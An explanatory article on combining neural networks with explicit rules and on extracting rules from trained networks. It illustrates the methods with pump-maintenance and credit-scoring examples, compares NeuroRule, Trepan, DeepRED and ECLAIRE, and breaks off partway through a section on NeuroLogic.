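# Combining deep learning with rules and rule extraction in industrial AI

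## Rules, neural networks and the ways of combining them

Companies automate decisions with rule-based systems and neural networks. A rule-based system applies rules of the form "IF conditions on named inputs THEN output", which a person can read and check. Experts write the rules, or a program learns them from data. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the function's outputs match known examples. Deep networks, which are behind most recent progress in AI, stack many layers of such calculations. They are black-box models, meaning that nobody can tell how they reached an output by reading the weights. A hybrid system combines a learned model with explicit rules, each of which helps produce, check or explain the output.

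### Whether to stop a pump

Take a plant that has to decide when to shut down a pump. The pump in *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a model from the manufacturer NETZSCH, has a maximum discharge pressure of 12 bar. It also cavitates (vapour bubbles form in the liquid and collapse against the metal) whenever the suction pressure drops below 0.75 bar. An engineer who knows this needs two rules:

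- IF discharge pressure is above 12 bar THEN stop the pump.
- IF suction pressure is below 0.75 bar THEN stop the pump.

These rules behave the same way every time, run on the cheapest controller and need no record of past failures. When a rule stops the pump, the operator can see why from the gauge. *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approaches in Industrial Monitoring* (De Gasperis and Facchini, 2025) lists these among the main strengths of rules and notes that simple thresholds are still the standard way to detect faults in heating and ventilation.

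Rules become harder to maintain as a plant grows. Someone has to learn the thresholds from the engineers and program them, which is slow. A few hundred interdependent rules are hard to change without breaking something, and adding a machine can mean revising many of them. Rules also cover only the cases their authors thought of. A failing pump bearing may raise vibration, temperature and pressure slightly at the same time, with each still inside its own limit, so no rule fires. Tighter limits would catch the fault but would also set off alarms on healthy pumps.

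Ney and Wehn (2025), in *ECNN*, tried a neural network on short vibration recordings from the pump maker KSB. Each recording has 800 readings along each of three axes and is labelled normal or abnormal. They trained the network on 107 pumps and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 108 pumps. The best plain network classified 73.4% of the recordings correctly, which is poor because about two thirds of the recordings were abnormal, so a program that always raised the alarm would have scored about 67% on the pooled data. KSB wanted 85%, plus at least one correct alarm on 98% of the pumps.

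A shortage of fault data was part of the problem. KSB had recordings from 633 pumps, but only 108 had been recorded in both healthy and faulty condition, and a newly built pump has no fault recordings. Hamilton and Ali (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, a review of methods for forecasting equipment failure, describe the same shortage across industry and attribute it to firms repairing machines before they break.

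The network also gives no reason for its decisions. It outputs a single number, and anything from 0.5 upwards counts as abnormal. Hamilton and Ali list the practical problems this causes. A manager has no grounds for choosing between the network and an experienced engineer who disagrees with it. Developers cannot easily see whether the network relies on a broken sensor. Regulators and customers may demand a rationale for each decision, and what the network has learned never becomes knowledge that engineers can reuse.

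To address this, Ney and Wehn reintroduced a rule, which measures how far a recording deviates from the pump's normal average and raises an alarm when the deviation exceeds a limit specific to that pump. They also built a second network that receives this deviation as an extra input, multiplied by a factor that varies from pump to pump. Since a new pump has only healthy recordings, they use those alone to set the factor. They start with a high factor, which makes the network wrongly flag many of the recordings, and lower it until fewer than 10% raise an alarm. With this procedure, the second network reached 81.5% accuracy, and the rule, tuned in a similar way, reached 82.6%.

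On some pumps the network's false alarms never fell below 10%, so Ney and Wehn used the rule for those instead. The combination reached 86.9%, with a correct alarm on 99.1% of the pumps. It was the only method they tried that met both of KSB's requirements without fault records from the pump in question. The combination improved accuracy on one company's pumps, but it doesn't explain its decisions, at least for the pumps where the network is still used.

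### The argument for hybrids

Hamilton and Ali argue for hybrids of rules and neural networks in maintenance, and Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) argue for them in AI generally in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*. Their reasoning is roughly that the network makes the system accurate by finding patterns in the data that nobody would have written down, while the rules enforce limits from known physics or company policy, however strange the input. They also expect that an auditor can see which rules contributed to a decision, and that the network needs fewer examples because it doesn't have to learn what engineers already know.

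Some evidence suggests that building physical laws into a neural network's training improves fault detection. Hamilton and Ali cite a 2023 experiment by Ren and colleagues on data from a real chiller plant, which supplies a building with cold water. The experiment used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and flags the ones it reproduces badly. Penalizing the network during training for breaking the laws of thermodynamics cut the false alarm rate by 77.4% and raised the fault detection rate by 14%, compared with an ordinary autoencoder.

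Hamilton and Ali concede that systems which integrate networks and logic this closely are still rare in maintenance, and that hybrids are more complicated to build and need people with several kinds of expertise. Chiatti and colleagues observe that industrial products already wrap their networks in hand-written code that enforces business logic, and that these systems work well enough to ship. Combining the two is therefore ordinary practice, and formal research has to improve on it, above all by giving firmer guarantees about how the whole system behaves. Some critics would avoid black-box models and use an interpretable model from the start, one simple enough that its structure explains its outputs. Only experiments on people can settle whether readable rules lead them to trust a system when it deserves trust.

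The expert systems of the 1980s consisted only of rules, which their builders compiled by interviewing specialists. In 1988 Stephen Gallant proposed connectionist expert systems, in which a neural network trained on examples replaces the hand-written rules and IF-THEN rules justify its conclusions. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method for extracting rules from a network to the same year. Many more followed in the 1990s, among them Towell and Shavlik's KBANN, which put rules into a network, trained it and then extracted rules from it. Research then slowed, possibly because neural networks had gone out of fashion, and revived with deep learning and the demand for explanations. Neuro-symbolic AI is now the umbrella term for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as rules, logic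 or program code. Chiatti and colleagues stretch it to cover AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, in which a network proposes steps and the proof checker Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct.

### What the rules do in a hybrid

Hybrids differ mainly in the job they give to the rules. For the pump, the four possibilities look like this:

- Extracting rules from the model: engineers derive from the trained network a rule such as IF vibration is high AND temperature is high THEN stop, in order to find out how the network behaves.
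- Explaining an output: the network raises an alarm, and the operator's screen shows beside it a rule that fits the case, such as IF suction pressure is below 0.75 bar THEN stop.
- Choosing or adjusting the output: in Ney and Wehn's system, a limit on false alarms determines whether the network or the threshold handles a given pump.
- Checking the output: a program rejects any maintenance plan that would shut down both of two redundant pumps at once, an example from Hamilton and Ali.

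Only extraction and explanation address why the network gave a particular output. A rule that chooses or checks can make the system more accurate or safer without making the network easier to understand. When the program rejects the plan for the two pumps, an auditor can read why the program rejected it but not why the network proposed it.

Some checks inspect a model's finished output, while others are built into the model, such as the shield layers that Chiatti and colleagues describe, which give zero probability to any output that would violate a constraint. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Industrial Configuration* (2026) applies this idea to language models that configure industrial products, using a symbolic reasoning engine to restrict the text as the model generates it. The paper rates this as the most mature neuro-symbolic approach for industrial assistants. Engineers can also add rules during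 training, as Ren and colleagues did with thermodynamics. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) calls this injection and counts 117 methods for it. A training penalty discourages violations but may not prevent them all, so a plant that needs a hard limit still needs a check.

### Accuracy, fidelity, coverage

Rules that somebody has extracted from a model need a measure of quality, and the common measures answer different questions. For a set of N cases:

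- Accuracy = (cases in which the output is correct) ÷ N. This applies to the model and to the rules alike.
- Fidelity = (cases in which the rules give the same output as the model) ÷ N.
- Coverage = (cases to which at least one rule applies) ÷ N. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call it completeness.

Comprehensibility, or how easily a person can understand the rules, has no formula, so researchers approximate it by counting the rules and the conditions in each. This is a rough measure, because even a short rule is unclear if people don't understand its inputs.

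Suppose a plant has trained a network to decide when to stop its pumps, and an engineer extracts two rules from it: IF vibration is above 7 mm/s THEN stop, and IF vibration is below 5 mm/s THEN run.

| Pump | Vibration (mm/s) | Correct decision | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | stop | stop | stop |
| 2 | 8.4 | stop | stop | stop |
| 3 | 8.0 | run | stop | stop |
| 4 | 7.8 | run | stop | stop |
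| 5 | 7.3 | run | stop | stop |
| 6 | 6.0 | run | run | no rule applies |
| 7 | 4.2 | run | run | run |
| 8 | 3.5 | run | run | run |
| 9 | 3.1 | stop | run | run |
| 10 | 2.6 | run | run | run |

The rules match the network on nine of the ten pumps, all except pump 6, so their fidelity is 90%. Their coverage is also 90%. The network is right about pumps 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10, which makes its accuracy 60%, and the rules are right about five pumps, or 50%. A program that never stopped any pump would have been 70% accurate. Pumps 3, 4 and 5 stand next to a compressor that shakes the floor, and pump 9 has a leaking seal, which causes hardly any vibration. The network gets all four wrong, and the rules repeat its mistakes.

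The rules are still useful, because an engineer who reads them will suspect at once that the network relies on vibration alone, which is its actual flaw. But the 90% does not measure how good the decisions are. Real models show the same gap between matching a network and predicting well. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that simple linear models closely matched a network's outputs but predicted worse than the network, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

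The rules' accuracy and fidelity cannot always be improved together. If the engineer changes the rules so that pump 3 keeps running, they become more accurate but less faithful to the network. Zhi-Hua Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, and *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) argues that the choice depends on what the rules are for. A plant that will replace the network with the rules should aim for accuracy, while one that will keep the network and wants to understand it should aim for fidelity, because rules that are more accurate than the network hide its faults.

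Fidelity can make a set of rules look better than it is in two ways. First, the score rises if cases that no rule covers are left out. The calculation above counts pump 6, which is uncovered, as a disagreement. Leaving it out would give 9 out of 9, or 100%, and a single rule that applies to only one pump could also score 100%. Second, the score can be high when one output is rare. If the network stops one pump in a hundred, the rule "always run" has 99% fidelity but misses every stop, the decision people are most likely to ask about. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a remedy for this second problem, which is to compute fidelity separately for each class of output.

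### Getting the rules out

*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes the scheme that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle used in the 1990s to classify rule extraction methods. The scheme's most lasting distinction is based on how much of the network's internal structure a method uses.

Pedagogical extraction uses only a network's inputs and outputs. The engineer runs a set of pump readings through the network, records its decisions, and trains a rule learner or decision tree on those decisions instead of the correct ones. This produces a surrogate model, a simpler model that reproduces the outputs of the black box. The method works on any model, including one from a supplier who keeps the weights secret. TREPAN is a standard early example. The rules are unreliable for conditions that the chosen readings don't cover. For example, if no reading has a suction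 pressure below 0.75 bar, the rules are guesswork for a cavitating pump.

Decompositional extraction derives rules from a network's weights. For example, a unit might receive three yes-or-no signals: high vibration with weight 3, high temperature with weight 2 and high noise with weight 1. The unit switches on when the total exceeds 4. Vibration and temperature total 5, but vibration and noise total only 4, and temperature and noise only 3. So the unit follows the rule IF vibration is high AND temperature is high THEN on, whatever the noise. The method does this for every unit and then substitutes the rules into one another, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs and outputs remain.

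Three signals allow eight combinations, fifty allow more than a million billion, and a deep network has a great many units. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) accordingly lists the amount of computation and scale among the problems of decompositional methods. These methods also have to treat each unit as on or off, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out, whereas most real units produce a range of values. Eclectic methods fall between decompositional and pedagogical ones, using the weights for guidance but writing rules directly from inputs to outputs. Of the 132 extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues surveyed, nearly half were pedagogical. Only 27 had runnable software, and just 10 of those were reusable libraries, which matters to a company that wants to use one of these methods.

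With any method, the rules can explain either the model's behaviour as a whole (a global explanation) or a single output (a local explanation). A local rule has to match the network only for inputs close to the case in question, so its fidelity is its agreement with the network on those inputs. This is easier to achieve, and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) accordingly describes local explanations as the more faithful of the two. A local rule is enough for an operator who wants to know why pump 3 has just stopped, but an engineer who has to approve the network for the whole plant needs global rules, which will probably fit less well.

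## Extracting rules from banks' credit-scoring networks

Credit scoring means sorting loan applicants into likely good payers and likely bad ones. A lender can train a neural network to do this using application forms, customers' account histories and the recorded outcomes of past loans. When the network rejects an applicant, the loan officer has to explain why, which is difficult because the network's reasoning is hard to interpret. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues call this lack of transparency a major drawback of neural networks in lending.

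In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) extracted global rules from networks trained on three sets of real loans. Two came from lenders in the Benelux countries. The third was the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 borrowers with 20 inputs each, such as the purpose of the loan and the state of the applicant's current account. The networks were tiny by present standards, with a single hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output. Two of the extraction methods they used are still the clearest examples of their kind, NeuroRule of the decompositional approach and Trepan of the pedagogical approach.

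### NeuroRule: taking a small network apart

*NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) explains its method on synthetic data, for which the correct rules are known. The data describe 1,000 people by nine attributes, including salary, commission, age, education, make of car and size of loan. A formula that uses only age and salary assigns each person to group A or group B. People under 40 belong to A if they earn between 50,000 and 100,000, people aged 40 to 59 if they earn between 75,000 and 125,000, and people aged 60 or over if they earn between 25,000 and 75,000. Everyone else belongs to B. Commission partly reveals salary, because only people earning less than 75,000 receive any. The data also contain 5% random perturbation.

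NeuroRule needs yes-or-no inputs, so each number becomes a series of questions, such as whether the salary is at least 25,000 and whether it is at least 50,000. This turned the nine attributes into 86 inputs, which fed four hidden units.

After training the network with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, NeuroRule first prunes it. For each connection into a hidden unit, it multiplies the connection's weight by the weight from that unit to the output, and deletes the connection if the product is small. If no product is small enough, it deletes the connection with the smallest one. It then retrains the network and repeats these steps until further pruning would push accuracy below a set limit, here 90%. Pruning left seven inputs, three hidden units and 17 of the several hundred connections, and the pruned network still classified 96.3% of the training cases correctly.

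Each hidden unit can still produce any value between −1 and 1, so writing a rule for every value is impossible. NeuroRule goes through the training cases one by one and puts each value into the nearest existing group, or starts a new group if none is near enough. It then replaces every value with its group's average. If this lowers accuracy too much, it repeats the process with narrower groups. In the example, the first and third units ended up with three values each and the second with two.

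That leaves 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, few enough to run each one through the rest of the network and list the results. The network assigns five of them to group A, and three rules describe those five. One of these rules is IF unit 2 is 0 AND unit 3 is −1 THEN group A.

The next step likewise extracts rules that relate the inputs to the hidden units. Unit 2 is 0 for people who are under 40 and earn less than 100,000. Unit 3 is −1 for people without commission, and also for people aged 60 or over who earn at least 25,000.

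Finally the method merges the two layers by substitution. Putting the conditions for units 2 and 3 into the rule above gives two candidates. One of them requires a person to be both under 40 and at least 60, so it can be thrown away. The other is the first of the four rules that remain:

- IF age is under 40 AND salary is under 100,000 AND commission is zero THEN A.
- IF age is under 40 AND salary is at least 50,000 but under 100,000 THEN A.
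- IF age is 40 to 59 AND salary is under 125,000 AND commission is zero THEN A.
- IF age is 60 or over AND salary is at least 25,000 AND commission is above zero THEN A.

Everyone else goes into B. Since zero commission means a salary of at least 75,000, these rules are equivalent to the original formula. C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees and rules directly from data, produced 18 rules from data on the same people. Some of them depended on house value or loan size, which do not affect which group a person belongs in.

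This was a favourable test because the data followed a short exact formula, and no such formula exists for who repays a loan. Even on this made-up data, the network was not more accurate overall. Lu and colleagues tried eight formulas, and on new cases the pruned network beat C4.5 on three, lost on four and tied on one, mostly by a few points. The advantage of using the network was that it gave shorter rules. These rules closely follow the pruned network, but pruning may change what the original network did, so a bank that wants to use the rules as its explanation should put either the pruned network or the rules themselves into service.

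### Trepan: asking the network

Trepan grows a decision tree without examining the network's internals. Each node tests the case and sends it down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Programs like C4.5 grow their trees from the training data alone. Every test divides the cases, so a test near the bottom of the tree may be based on only a dozen of them.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), avoid this shortage of cases by having the network classify new ones. Their algorithm, Trepan, first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. It then requires a minimum number of cases at each node, 1,000 in their experiments. If only 120 real applicants reach a node, Trepan generates 880 more and has the network classify them. It draws a random value for each input, choosing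 each value roughly as often as it occurs in the training data. The generated applicants must also meet the conditions higher up the tree, so everyone generated on the "yes" branch of "savings under 500 euros" has savings below that amount.

Apart from those constraints, Trepan draws each input separately. It may therefore generate a 20-year-old applicant who has spent 15 years in the same job, and the network's prediction for that applicant will influence Trepan's next split, even though no real applicant would fit this description.

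Its questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", known as an m-of-n split. Suppose 800 applicants, real and invented, have reached a node, and there are three warning signs: low savings, a short time in the job, and past arrears. Each of the eight combinations of signs occurs in 100 applicants. The network rejects only the 400 applicants with two or more signs.

Trepan scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. If a share p of a group is rejected, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when half are rejected and 0 when all or none are. Before any question is asked, half the applicants are rejected, so the uncertainty is 1. Asking about low savings splits them into two groups of 400, with 300 rejections in one and 100 in the other. The uncertainty in each group is 0.81, so the gain is 0.19. Trepan then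 divides the gain by the uncertainty of the split itself, calculated with the same formula but with p as the share of applicants who answer yes. This split is even, so its uncertainty is 1 and the score stays at 0.19.

The other two signs would score the same, so say Trepan starts with savings. It then adds conditions one at a time, each time either keeping m as it is or raising it by one, and continues as long as the score improves:

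| Question | Yes (of whom rejected) | No (of whom rejected) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings? | 400 (300) | 400 (100) | 0.19 |
| At least 1 of: low savings, short time in job? | 600 (400) | 200 (0) | 0.38 |
| At least 2 of: low savings, short time in job, past arrears? | 400 (400) | 400 (0) | 1.00 |

The last question reproduces the network's behaviour exactly. A tree limited to one sign per question would need five questions to do the same.

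At each step, Trepan extends the tree at the unfinished node with the highest score. The score is the share of cases that reach the node multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network still disagree. A node that receives 40% of applicants and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. One that receives 10% and agrees on 70% scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so Trepan extends the first, even though the tree agrees with the network less often at the second. A node becomes a leaf once the network almost certainly gives the same answer for every case that reaches it, and the user can cap the size of the tree.

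Craven and Shavlik capped the extracted decision tree at 15 questions and tested the method on four data sets, none of them from banking. One covers promoters, which are stretches of DNA that switch genes on, and another records how members of the US Congress voted.

| Data | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: Trepan | Accuracy: C4.5 | Trepan's fidelity | Questions: Trepan | Questions: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
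| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Trepan's trees were one to three points less accurate than the network but always more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data. On the promoter data, that lead could have been due to chance. Trepan's trees look smaller than they are because an m-of-n question contains several conditions. Measured by number of conditions, they were longer than the directly learned trees on three of the four data sets.

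Trepan does not reliably beat a tree learned directly from the data. *NN2Rules* (2022) compares the two on four other data sets. Trepan led by about four points on one and about three on another, and was level on the third. On the fourth, where the task is to predict people's income from census answers, it scored 84.5% against 84.3%. Those answers are the closest of the four data sets to a loan application, so a lender that only wants a readable model might not need to train a network.

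### From rules to a table for the loan officer

On the credit data, Baesens and colleagues found that the rules from NeuroRule and the trees from Trepan were compact and compared well in accuracy with both C4.5 and logistic regression, the usual statistical method in banking. NeuroRule's rules were especially short. These accuracies should be compared with that of a program that approves everybody, which is right 70% of the time on the German data because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good payers. One can hope to beat that by only a few points.

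Even a short list of rules is awkward to use at a desk. The officer has to try the rules one after another, two of them may apply to the same person, and an applicant whom none of them covers falls to a default at the end that gives no reason at all. Baesens and colleagues therefore converted the rules into decision tables, which list every possible combination of conditions exactly once, with its outcome. The four NeuroRule rules from the made-up data show what this does. Three age bands and six salary bands give 18 combinations, and merging neighbours with the same outcome leaves nine:

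| Age | Salary | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | under 50,000 | B |
| Under 40 | 50,000 to under 100,000 | A |
| Under 40 | 100,000 or more | B |
| 40 to 59 | under 75,000 | B |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to under 125,000 | A |
| 40 to 59 | 125,000 or more | B |
| 60 or over | under 25,000 | B |
| 60 or over | 25,000 to under 75,000 | A |
| 60 or over | 75,000 or more | B |

The table no longer includes commission, and it shows that the favoured salary band first rises with age and then falls, which is hard to see in the list. Every person, including those in B, belongs in exactly one row, so the officer can point to the row that decided the case. Gaps and contradictions would show up as empty or double entries. If a manager finds a row absurd, either the network has a flaw or there is something odd in the old loans.

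The table grows quickly because each new condition multiplies the number of combinations, and merging them helps only when neighbouring outcomes agree. Mues and colleagues later compared decision tables with decision diagrams, which draw the conditions as a branching chart and let branches that continue identically share the rest of the path. The case for tables rested on these properties of the format, and researchers only later tested which format people follow best.

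### Comparing the extractors

Two decades after NeuroRule and Trepan there were many extraction methods and little to tell a bank which to choose. Vilone, Rizzo and Longo took this up in *A comparative analysis of rule-based, model-agnostic methods for explainable artificial intelligence* (2020). They ran four extractors, scored the resulting rules on six measures, and concluded that such measures can pick out the better methods. All four extractors were pedagogical. Besides Trepan, they were:

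- C4.5Rule-PANE, which has the network label the training data plus a batch of random new cases, and then runs C4.5 on the result.
- REFNE, which also adds random cases and looks for values that always go with one output, first singly, then in pairs, then in threes. It allows no rule more than three conditions, on the ground that people cannot follow longer ones.
- RxREN, which removes inputs the network can do without and then works out, for each remaining input, the range of values that goes with each output.

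A larger test did not support this optimistic conclusion. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) added a fifth extractor, RxNCM, a variant of RxREN, and scored the rules on eight measures across 15 data sets. No method was consistently best, partly because the study weighted all the measures equally even though some conflict with each other. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on every data set but also produced by far the most unwieldy rules. For the census data it produced 1,152 rules with an average of 16.5 conditions each, while Trepan described the same network in nine rules, with 90% fidelity compared with 98% for C4.5Rule-PANE. An auditor who will run the rules on a computer and a loan officer who has to read them would choose different methods, so no overall ranking can suit both.

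One of the 15 data sets is about credit. It has 23 inputs for each of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, and the task is to predict who will fail to pay.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Coverage | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 2,885 | 14.6 | 100% | 74.8% | 94.2% |
| REFNE | 8,467 | 1.6 | 94.4% | 70.2% | 81.9% |
| RxREN | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 77.9% | 92.5% |
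| RxNCM | 1 | 1.0 | 99.9% | 77.8% | 92.5% |
| Trepan | 3 | 12.3 | 100% | 77.9% | 92.5% |

RxREN extracted one short rule that predicts every customer will pay, so it can't explain why the network flagged anyone as a risk. The rule still has complete coverage, the joint highest accuracy and over 92% fidelity. Its accuracy is high because about 78% of customers did pay, and its fidelity is high because the network predicted payment for more than nine in ten. Trepan's three rules cover both outcomes, but their accuracy and fidelity equal RxREN's to four decimal places, so they explain hardly more of the network's refusals. Fidelity can therefore be high even when the rules fail to explain a rare output, and in lending the rare output is the refusal, which is the decision people dispute.

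### Why it worked on loans

Credit scoring suits rule extraction unusually well. It has few inputs and only two outputs. Loan officers and applicants both understand the inputs' names, so conditions can use "purpose of the loan" or "owns a house" directly. Many inputs are already categories, and the numeric ones (age, income, term) fall into bands that banks use anyway, so turning them into yes-or-no questions loses little information.

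On a data set of capital letters, with 16 numerical inputs and 26 possible outputs, Vilone and Longo measured a fidelity of 15% for Trepan and 80% for C4.5Rule-PANE, which produced 13,826 rules. Trepan's tree could have no more than 15 questions, which is plenty to separate good payers from bad ones but far too few to distinguish 26 letters.

NeuroRule also needs a small network because decompositional methods scale badly, so deep networks required other methods. Pruning can reduce a network to something like 18 combinations of hidden values only if most inputs are dispensable, as they were in the synthetic data.

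Named inputs are harder to find outside banking. Each vibration recording from KSB's pumps consists of 2,400 readings, and a rule such as "IF reading 412 is above 0.3 AND reading 1,907 is below 0.1 THEN abnormal" could match the network perfectly and still mean nothing to an engineer. Somebody would first have to convert the readings into quantities that engineers recognize, such as the strength of the vibration at the speed of the shaft. Banks did not need this step because their application forms already provided named inputs.

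## Extracting rules from deep networks

NeuroRule needed only one round of substitution because its network had a single hidden layer. Most decompositional methods assume such a network, according to *NN2Rules*. A deep network needs a round of substitution for every layer, and each round can multiply the number of rules.

Suppose a network with three hidden layers decides whether to stop a pump, and one rule about its third hidden layer is IF unit A is above 0.5 AND unit B is below 0.2 THEN stop. Suppose also that every condition on a hidden layer holds in three situations, each described by two conditions on the layer below. Any of A's situations can occur with any of B's, so rewriting the rule in terms of the second layer gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules with four conditions each. Rewriting those in terms of the first layer turns each into 3⁴ = 81 rules, which makes 729 in total, with eight conditions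 each. Rewriting these in terms of the sensor readings gives 729 × 3⁸, or about 4.8 million rules. Many of them would contradict themselves or repeat others, and deleting those helps, but every further layer multiplies the number that remain.

### DeepRED: one layer at a time

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) developed DeepRED to extract rules from networks with several hidden layers, and knew of no earlier method tested on such a network. DeepRED runs the training cases through the network and records the value of every unit. It then uses the C4.5 algorithm to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. For every condition in those rules, it grows another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds. It repeats this down to the inputs, merges the rules from all the layers by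 substitution, and deletes rules that contradict themselves.

Using the hidden layers helps rule extraction when no single input is informative. Zilke and colleagues hand-built a network that determines whether an odd number of its eight yes-or-no inputs are "yes". A tree trained on the network's answers never did better than guessing, because no single input helps predict the result. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on all the others. It needed 128 rules with eight conditions each, which is the shortest way to express the function in rules of this form.

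DeepRED often failed to finish on other networks. Zilke and colleagues ran it 141 times with different settings on five small networks, and about 46% of the runs hit the limit of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours, mostly during merging. The hardest case was a network that distinguishes a handwritten 1 from other digits, which had only 15 hidden units but 784 inputs, one for each pixel. DeepRED finished 4 of 21 runs on it, and only after the researchers had removed inputs the network didn't need. A later version, REM-D, saves memory by merging rules as soon as it extracts them, but it still combines every situation that satisfies one condition with every situation that satisfies the next.

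### ECLAIRE: translating whole rules

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this multiplication by translating all the conditions of a rule together. For the pump, their method, ECLAIRE, would work like this:

1. Run the training readings through the network, and record its decisions and the values of the units in one hidden layer.
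2. Learn rules that predict the decision from those values, using C5.0, the successor of C4.5. One of them might be the rule about A and B.
3. For each rule, mark every reading as true or false, depending on whether the whole IF part holds. Then learn rules that predict this mark directly from the sensor readings.
4. Give every rule that predicts "true" the original conclusion, for example IF vibration is above 6 mm/s AND temperature is above 80 °C THEN stop.
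5. Repeat this for the other hidden layers and pool all the rules.

If step 3 finds three situations in which the rule about A and B applies, the result is three rules, whereas substitution could have produced millions. The number of rules adds up across layers instead of multiplying. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that the running time grows at most in proportion to d × N³ × m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training cases and m the number of units in the widest layer. Doubling the number of layers therefore at most roughly doubles the running time, but doubling the number of training cases can increase it eightfold.

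They tested ECLAIRE on six data sets, using a 2016 laptop and a limit of six hours per run. One is synthetic, with 1,000 cases of ten numbers each, and the correct output depends only on whether exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1, a pattern known as XOR. Two contain about 1,000 measurements of gene activity per breast cancer patient, for predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors or which of two tissue types it belongs to. Two come from particle physics, one from a gamma-ray telescope (19,020 cases, 10 inputs) and one from a neutrino detector (130,065 cases, 50 inputs). The last is the set of capital letters on which Trepan did badly. The table also shows a plain pedagogical method, which trains C5.0 on the network's answers.

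| Data | ECLAIRE: accuracy | ECLAIRE: fidelity | ECLAIRE: rules | ECLAIRE: time | Plain C5.0: fidelity | Plain C5.0: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 | 4 s | 53.0% | 1 |
| Tumour receptors | 94.1% | 94.7% | 48 | 61 s | 93.0% | 22 |
| Tumour tissue type | 88.9% | 89.4% | 30 | 54 s | 89.3% | 13 |
| Telescope | 84.6% | 87.4% | 396 | 58 s | 85.4% | 58 |
| Neutrino detector | 91.4% | 94.6% | 1,485 | 49 min | 94.1% | 151 |
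| Letters | 55.7% | 55.7% | 1,219 | 8 min | 60.3% | 468 |

ECLAIRE clearly outperformed the older decompositional methods. One of these, an improved version of DeepRED, took 12 minutes on the telescope data and produced 5,143 rules with 81.0% fidelity. The number of rules it produced also varied widely on XOR, averaging 9,150 across five repetitions with a standard deviation of 16,010.

ECLAIRE's gain over the plain method is much smaller. On the four medical and physics data sets it is at most two percentage points, and ECLAIRE's rule sets are two to ten times as long. The gain is large only on XOR, where plain C5.0 found nothing to split on. A company could reasonably start with the plain method, which also runs faster, and switch to ECLAIRE if the fidelity is poor.

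In the tissue data, 91.3% of the patients have the same type, so always naming that type would be more accurate than using ECLAIRE's rules. On the letters, ECLAIRE did worse than the plain method, and both were far below the network's accuracy of 95%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 outputs, only a few training cases satisfy the IF part of any one rule, which makes it hard to learn a translation. Treating the inputs as an additional layer raised the fidelity to 64.7%. For every method, they tried several settings and reported the one that did best on the test data, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

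A cancer researcher could read 48 rules with about three conditions each and check whether the genes in them make sense. The telescope rules contain about 1,500 conditions and the neutrino rules more than 8,000, which is too many to read through. Even a short set is harder to use than it looks, because ECLAIRE decides by majority vote among all the rules that apply. A rule ending in THEN stop is only one vote, so a reader cannot conclude from it alone that the pump will stop.

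### NeuroLogic: starting from a few units

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from a single hidden layer, which lets it handle larger networks. For each output, it looks for units whose values separate the cases with that output from the rest. A unit's score is the share of cases with that output for which its value is at or above a threshold, plus the share of other cases for which its value is below the threshold. Suppose 100 readings come from pumps that should stop and 900 from pumps that should run, and a unit's value is at or above the threshold for 90 readings in each group. Its score for "stop" is then 90/100 + 810/900 = 1.8. A useless unit scores about 1 and a perfect one scores 2.

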